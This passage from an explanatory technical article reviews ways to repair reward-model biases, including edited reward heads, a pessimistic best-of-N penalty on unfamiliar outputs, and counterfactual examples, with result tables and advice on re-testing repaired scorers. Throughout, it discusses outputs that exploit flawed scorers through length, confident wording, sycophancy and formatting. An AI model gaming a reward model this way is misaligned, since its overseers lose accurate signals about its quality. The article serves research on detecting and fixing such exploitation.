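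The edit adds no computation when the reward model scores a response, and 200 unlabelled pairs are nearly always enough to choose the same main edit as a full dataset would. Preparing the edits takes more work, because it requires the model's internal representations, about 54,000 comparisons and a set of rewrites. The method also can't target an attribute that nobody has listed, such as triple spacing.

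### Marking down unfamiliar outputs

*From Curiosity to Caution* leaves the whole reward model unchanged and alters how best-of-N uses its scores. The method, called caution or pessimism, assumes that a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those it usually sees. The researchers sample ordinary responses from the base policy and train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of each. The prediction error is usually larger for an unusual response, so it serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Best-of-N then selects the response with the highest value of

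score − λ × squared prediction error

The researchers trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K problems and tested it with Llama 3.2 3B as the base policy. The table shows the share of winners that were correct at N = 512 on GSM8K, on harder mathematics problems and on a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Score only | Score and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
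| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the score alone peaked at 79.3% before falling. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and lost only 1.5 points by N = 512, although the text describes the improvement as steady for all N. On the two harder tests, the penalty reduced the harm from a bad reward model, but ignoring the reward model altogether worked best.

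Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and the researchers observe that the penalty favours responses that follow it. Their example of an overrated response had both a wrong answer and the wrong format, so it can't be used to separate the effect of correctness from the effect of format.

The penalty needs no human labels, but each candidate requires two more passes through a network, which can run in parallel with the scoring. Larger predictors reproduced the representations more closely but selected fewer correct answers, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well.

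This repair suits the rare errors in Wahi's five-output example, which do harm only when N is large. It does little about a preference for something ordinary, such as confident wording, because confident answers are familiar. It also adds a preference for typical responses, which penalises unusual but excellent answers.

### Probing the repaired scorer

Removing one preference can strengthen another. Suppose a reward head gives 2 points per unit of length and 1 point per unit of confident wording. In the data, long answers tend to hedge, so the direction for length is (1, −0.5). Applying the formula from *BiasReducer* with λ = 1 changes the weights from (2, 1) to (0.8, 1.6). The score no longer correlates with length across the data, but the reward for confident wording has grown by 60%. If two answers are equally confident, the longer one still gains 0.8 points per extra unit of length.

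Something similar may have happened to OffsetBias, which in Zhang and colleagues' tests had a stronger preference for lists after training against other biases.

The four papers measured little of this:

| Repair | Measured again afterwards | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual examples | The feature or features under repair | Effects on the other features |
| Agreement penalty | Nothing, as the researchers did not test it | All effects on real models |
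| Edited reward head | Length and wordiness; sycophancy after training only | Confidence, hedging, formatting and emojis in the selected or trained outputs |
| Pessimistic best-of-N | Correctness | Any named preference |

*BiasReducer* comes closest to measuring side effects in a comparison that applied only the sycophancy edit. On Arena-StyleConflict, which concerns length and formatting, that edit raised one reward model's accuracy by 11.5 points and lowered another's by 1.3. An edit named after one attribute can therefore change how a reward model treats others, by an amount that varies between models. The researchers also checked whether the network's output for one attribute tracked the others, and found little overlap. But the edit follows C, which can include several attributes even when the outputs are well separated, as in the length and confidence example.

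To check a repair, an examiner should score the same candidates with the old and new scorers and compare the winners at several values of N. The comparison should cover every feature in the original examination and any new one a reader notices among the winners. With pessimistic best-of-N, the new scorer is the score minus the penalty. Counterfactual pairs can then show whether a change in the winners reflects a change in what the scorer rewards. Some pairs should contain a feature that deserves credit, such as extra length that supplies a missing fact, because a scorer that now marks it down needs another repair.

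The examiner also needs new candidates, because the old pool may contain few outputs that exploit the repaired scorer. Bukharin and colleagues found them by repeating their adversarial search after each repair.
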